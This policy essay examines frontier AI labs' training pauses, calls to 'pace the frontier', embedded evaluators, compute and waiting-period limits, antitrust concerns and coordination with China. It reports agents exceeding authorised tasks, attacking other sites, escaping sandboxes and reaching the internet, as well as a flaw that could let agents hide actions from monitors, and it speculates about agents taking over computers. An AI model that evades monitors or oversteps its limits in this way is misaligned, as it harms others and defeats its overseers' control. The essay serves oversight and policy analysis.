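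| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks | Its planned October release | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra | Shelved | Google released four Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic, November | Precaution over theft and alignment | Start of pretraining for its next model | Other research; two releases on 9 November | At least six weeks | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |
| Anthropic, November | Weak detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | Development | Until detection improves | As above |

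In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, but only for models heading towards release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

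The September pause was broader. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the Press Trust of India reported that it then queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

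OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, restarting reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements could have believed that training was still on hold. A competitor that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did would have needed another way to learn that training had resumed.

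The repairs may not have been complete either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

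Anthropic's November delay is different because no accident preceded it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and the lead on Epoch AI's index changes often enough to support him. If rivals overtake the leader as often as they have since 2024, a six-week delay gives a rival about a 45% chance of taking the lead before the delay ends.

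Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement there could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. A large index was adding the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't panic.

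### Short stops during an acceleration

The pauses show that laboratories can slow down despite competition. They are much weaker evidence that a laboratory would slow down because AI research in general was moving too fast, since most of them followed a failure of the company's own security or alignment, or a model too risky to sell. A company whose agents are attacking other businesses has ordinary reasons to stop them, such as lawsuits and pressure from angry senators.

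The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, about a sixth of the five months from July to November, and much of the company's work continued during the August one. Several entries in the table concern releases, and holding back a release need not slow research. A laboratory that keeps a model for internal use can even put more chips into research, because it doesn't have to serve that model to the public.

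METR found that, over roughly the same months, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, even though it had suspended some of its training environments for part of that time. Progress might have been faster without the suspension, but a laboratory can pause part of its work and still accelerate rapidly overall. METR's assessment has no data on whether OpenAI's more numerous pauses slowed its progress.

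Rivals' behaviour during the pauses does not clearly show whether laboratories slow down when others do. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, but the pause was not yet public, and the model must have been ready well before. Google had more warning of Anthropic's delay, which appeared in the prospectus on 26 October, and released another frontier model on 18 November. This is consistent with laboratories racing, although Google may have fixed its schedule months earlier. The events of August are more hopeful, because OpenAI and Anthropic held back some work at about the same time, but each had just had its own accident and may have been responding to that rather than to the other.

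### The calls to slow down

The AI company employees who signed July's statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, wanted the American government to act. They did not ask their employers to stop alone, which would have risked letting less cautious competitors get ahead.

Amodei took up their phrase in September. He had previously argued that slowing the technology was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed course partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through its growing ability to build the next generation. He also thought that a group of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could within 6–12 months take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

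He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Today's models are good enough to study, so he believes "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each laboratory, a common limit on pace among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. He uses the term pacing to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and evaluators time to confirm it, while training continues.

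The replies offered more support than commitment. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes a 14 September post in which he warned that people could lose control of the future to AI, or that one person or company could gain too much power. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind also supported the call. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

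Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model, according to ETV Bharat. The delay is a fair counterexample to the claim that companies never show restraint, but it is weak evidence that research slowed.

By 30 November both leading companies had more detailed proposals. In the second part of his essay, Amodei still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", because he wants AI's benefits, fears that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first, and believes safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong, and whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The answer to the second question would show whether Amodei wants to stop but can't,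 or wants to keep going.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and safeguards that a company must demonstrate before crossing each level of capability. It says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", without giving a figure. The company complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This is the trust problem of the stag hunt, and a reason for laboratories to publish more about their own pauses, including when they end.

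The two companies disagree about who should set the limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that OpenAI's version depends on an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block training or deployment. OpenAI doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

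### Outside evaluators, promised and delivered

Of its promises, Anthropic has gone furthest towards keeping the one about evaluators. Amodei had conceded that his company's safety reports, however long, had a basic weakness: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator who works inside the company can look for what the reports left out.

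On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's staff had started work there. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six of them have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

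Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit, is reviewing the August risk report's section on biological and chemical weapons and needs approval to publish. Accenture's work is also at an early stage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, and that Anthropic wants evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does.

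Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, too small, and without any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would often have to decline an audit. This is a serious objection to treating METR as a regulator, and Amodei invited it by comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have legal authority. METR can't make Anthropic stop, but its ties evidently don't prevent it from embarrassing the company, since it has published a finding that Anthropic's August report understated the company's acceleration.

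OpenAI's progress is harder to judge. It let METR and Redwood carry out their pilot review, but thezvi thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to hide. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations.

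Amodei's other two steps have made less progress. American laboratories have no common limit on the pace of research. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that it will be hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

### A quantity to limit

An agreement to go "slower" would be too vague, because companies need to know exactly what they are giving up. In *Pacing AI via compute reallocation*, the AI Futures Project proposes limiting the share of computing power that laboratories use for research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wants that share to fall from about half to about a tenth. Laboratories could use the freed chips to serve customers, so they would still earn something from equipment they have to pay for anyway.

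Ajeya Cotra's assumptions allow a rough estimate of the effect of cutting research computing to a fifth. She treats labour and computing power as equally important, so the cut would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by the square root of a fifth, or 0.45. She estimated that this progress had sped up two- to threefold, so the cut would bring it to 0.9 to 1.3 times the old pace, roughly cancelling the recent acceleration. The cut would slow progress more if AI agents supply much of the labour, because they run on the same chips. If they supplied all of a laboratory's labour, its algorithmic progress would fall to a fifth of its previous pace.

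The main objection is that a fixed share of a growing total soon becomes a large amount. Anthropic's safety policy treats a threefold yearly increase in computing power as normal. At that rate, a tenth of a laboratory's computing power would equal half of what it has today after about 18 months. An agreement could lower the share each year or cap the amount, though a cap would make buying chips less worthwhile and meet more resistance from investors.

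Amodei prefers a waiting period before a new model helps to develop its successors. Anthropic's own is 14 days, and under his proposed law an agency could extend the 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt, because the same wait slows research more when the feedback loop is faster. A laboratory that must always wait 90 days does its research with a model that is 90 days old, and how much that costs depends on how quickly models are making research faster:

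| Length of wait | Research speed doubles every year | Every four months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% slower | 8% slower | 28% slower |
| 60 days | 11% slower | 29% slower | 75% slower |
| 90 days | 16% slower | 40% slower | 88% slower |

These immediate losses would build up, because slower research also delays the next model. Still, Anthropic's 14 days would hardly matter unless research was already speeding up extremely fast, while 90 days could matter a good deal at rates some laboratories may soon reach.

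A company might avoid the wait by making many small updates, none of them different enough to count as a new model. The rule could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed the wait, so that small gains add up.

OpenAI wants thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and tends to fall steadily as models get more capable. OpenAI has agreed to publish its own figures over time, and Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure.

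Perplexity is difficult to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted, because models break text into different pieces. If two models both give a word a probability of one in sixteen, but one reads it as a single piece and the other as two pieces with a probability of one in four each, their perplexities per piece are 16 and 4, although they predict the word equally well. Scoring every model per letter on the same secret text would fix this. Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which per-letter scoring wouldn't fix. Those gains are a large part of what makes a model useful for research, so OpenAI proposes to use other tests as well.

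The waiting period seems the best of these limits to start with, because it targets automated research directly and a company can obey it without revealing how it trains its models.

### Checking the limit

An inspector could verify a waiting period from the date training ended and the log of who used the model afterwards. The company already has both. Anthropic's embedded evaluators might be able to check the 14-day rule now, if the company shows them which projects it has classed as safety work.

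A limit on research computing is harder to check, because the company decides what to call each job. It could label an experiment as product development, or train a research model on chips that it says are serving customers. Anthropic runs 30,000 agents at once on one of its platforms, and six evaluators can't read all of their work.

Inspectors wouldn't have to read every computing job. Suppose a company secretly spends 5% of its supposed customer computing on research. If an inspector draws 60 jobs at random, with each job's chance proportional to its size, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will be hidden research. This works only if the list of jobs is complete and the inspector can recognise research. Electricity bills and cloud contracts would help inspectors check that the list is complete, since they show how much computing the company uses in total, including capacity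 it rents elsewhere.

The greater obstacle is that evaluators need a company's permission to inspect it and to report what they find. Anthropic counts computing and training data among the commercially sensitive information that it shares with evaluators but does not publish, and it dropped METR's planned check on how it divides its computing power. A rival asked to slow down would have to trust METR's word about numbers the rival couldn't see. That might be enough if every laboratory used the same evaluators under the same terms, and if those evaluators could report a breach without the company's consent. At present each company chooses its own evaluators and negotiates the terms.

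Reluctant companies pose another problem. thezvi doubts that anyone can write a rule for risk reports that would be hard for Meta or xAI to game if they wanted to, and he extends the warning to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Dates and computing records leave less room for interpretation than reports do, so they are better suited to such companies.

### Antitrust law

An agreement among competitors to release better products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Lawyers have started to offer advice, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

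A safety motive may not protect the companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, because antitrust law assumes that competition is good for the public and leaves exceptions to Congress. Laboratories that agreed to slow down for safety would be making a similar argument.

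Laboratories can reduce their antitrust risk by each adopting the same precaution independently, as OpenAI did when it followed Anthropic on evaluators, or by sharing safety findings. Amodei's proposal for legislation also avoids much of the risk of OpenAI's proposed agreement between laboratories, because companies don't conspire by obeying a law. In the meantime, the government could use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that officials have approved for national defence.

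The objection to any such protection is that the companies might abuse it. Laboratories that slow down together also avoid the expense of competing, and could keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Congress could reduce this danger by protecting only a specific limit, such as the waiting period, for a fixed time and under a public official's supervision. The laboratories would still have to compete on price and for customers, so the agreement would do little for a company that only wanted less competition.

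### An understanding with China

Amodei aims for an extra year or two, but he puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If Chinese laboratories keep their present pace, the United States can delay by at most that long before they catch up, whether it stops briefly or slows down gradually. To gain two years without losing the lead, the United States would have to slow China down or persuade it to slow down too.

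After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China, in its statement the next day, called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit how fast either country's laboratories work.

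Amodei wants to go further while also keeping export controls, which deny China the best chips. These aims conflict. For instance, a limit on the share of computing spent on research would leave American companies with far more research than Chinese ones, and Beijing could see it as a way to keep China permanently in second place. American negotiators could answer that a slowdown by the leader gives the follower time to catch up, and that an AI system outside anyone's control would endanger both countries. They could also offer to relax the export controls as verification improves, but that would give up some of the pressure Amodei wants to keep.

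A slowdown agreed between two governments would be harder to verify than one between two companies in San Francisco. Satellite images can show a large data centre and help analysts estimate its power supply, but they can't show whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its laboratories' records any time soon.

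The United States could start slowing down under a national rule, without waiting for a treaty, because a single 90-day wait would fit within its lead over China. thezvi thinks the lead is larger in practice, because Chinese companies that caught up would still struggle to advance the frontier themselves. A law could also let officials shorten later waits if Chinese models came closer. But the less China did in return, the sooner the United States would have to speed up again.
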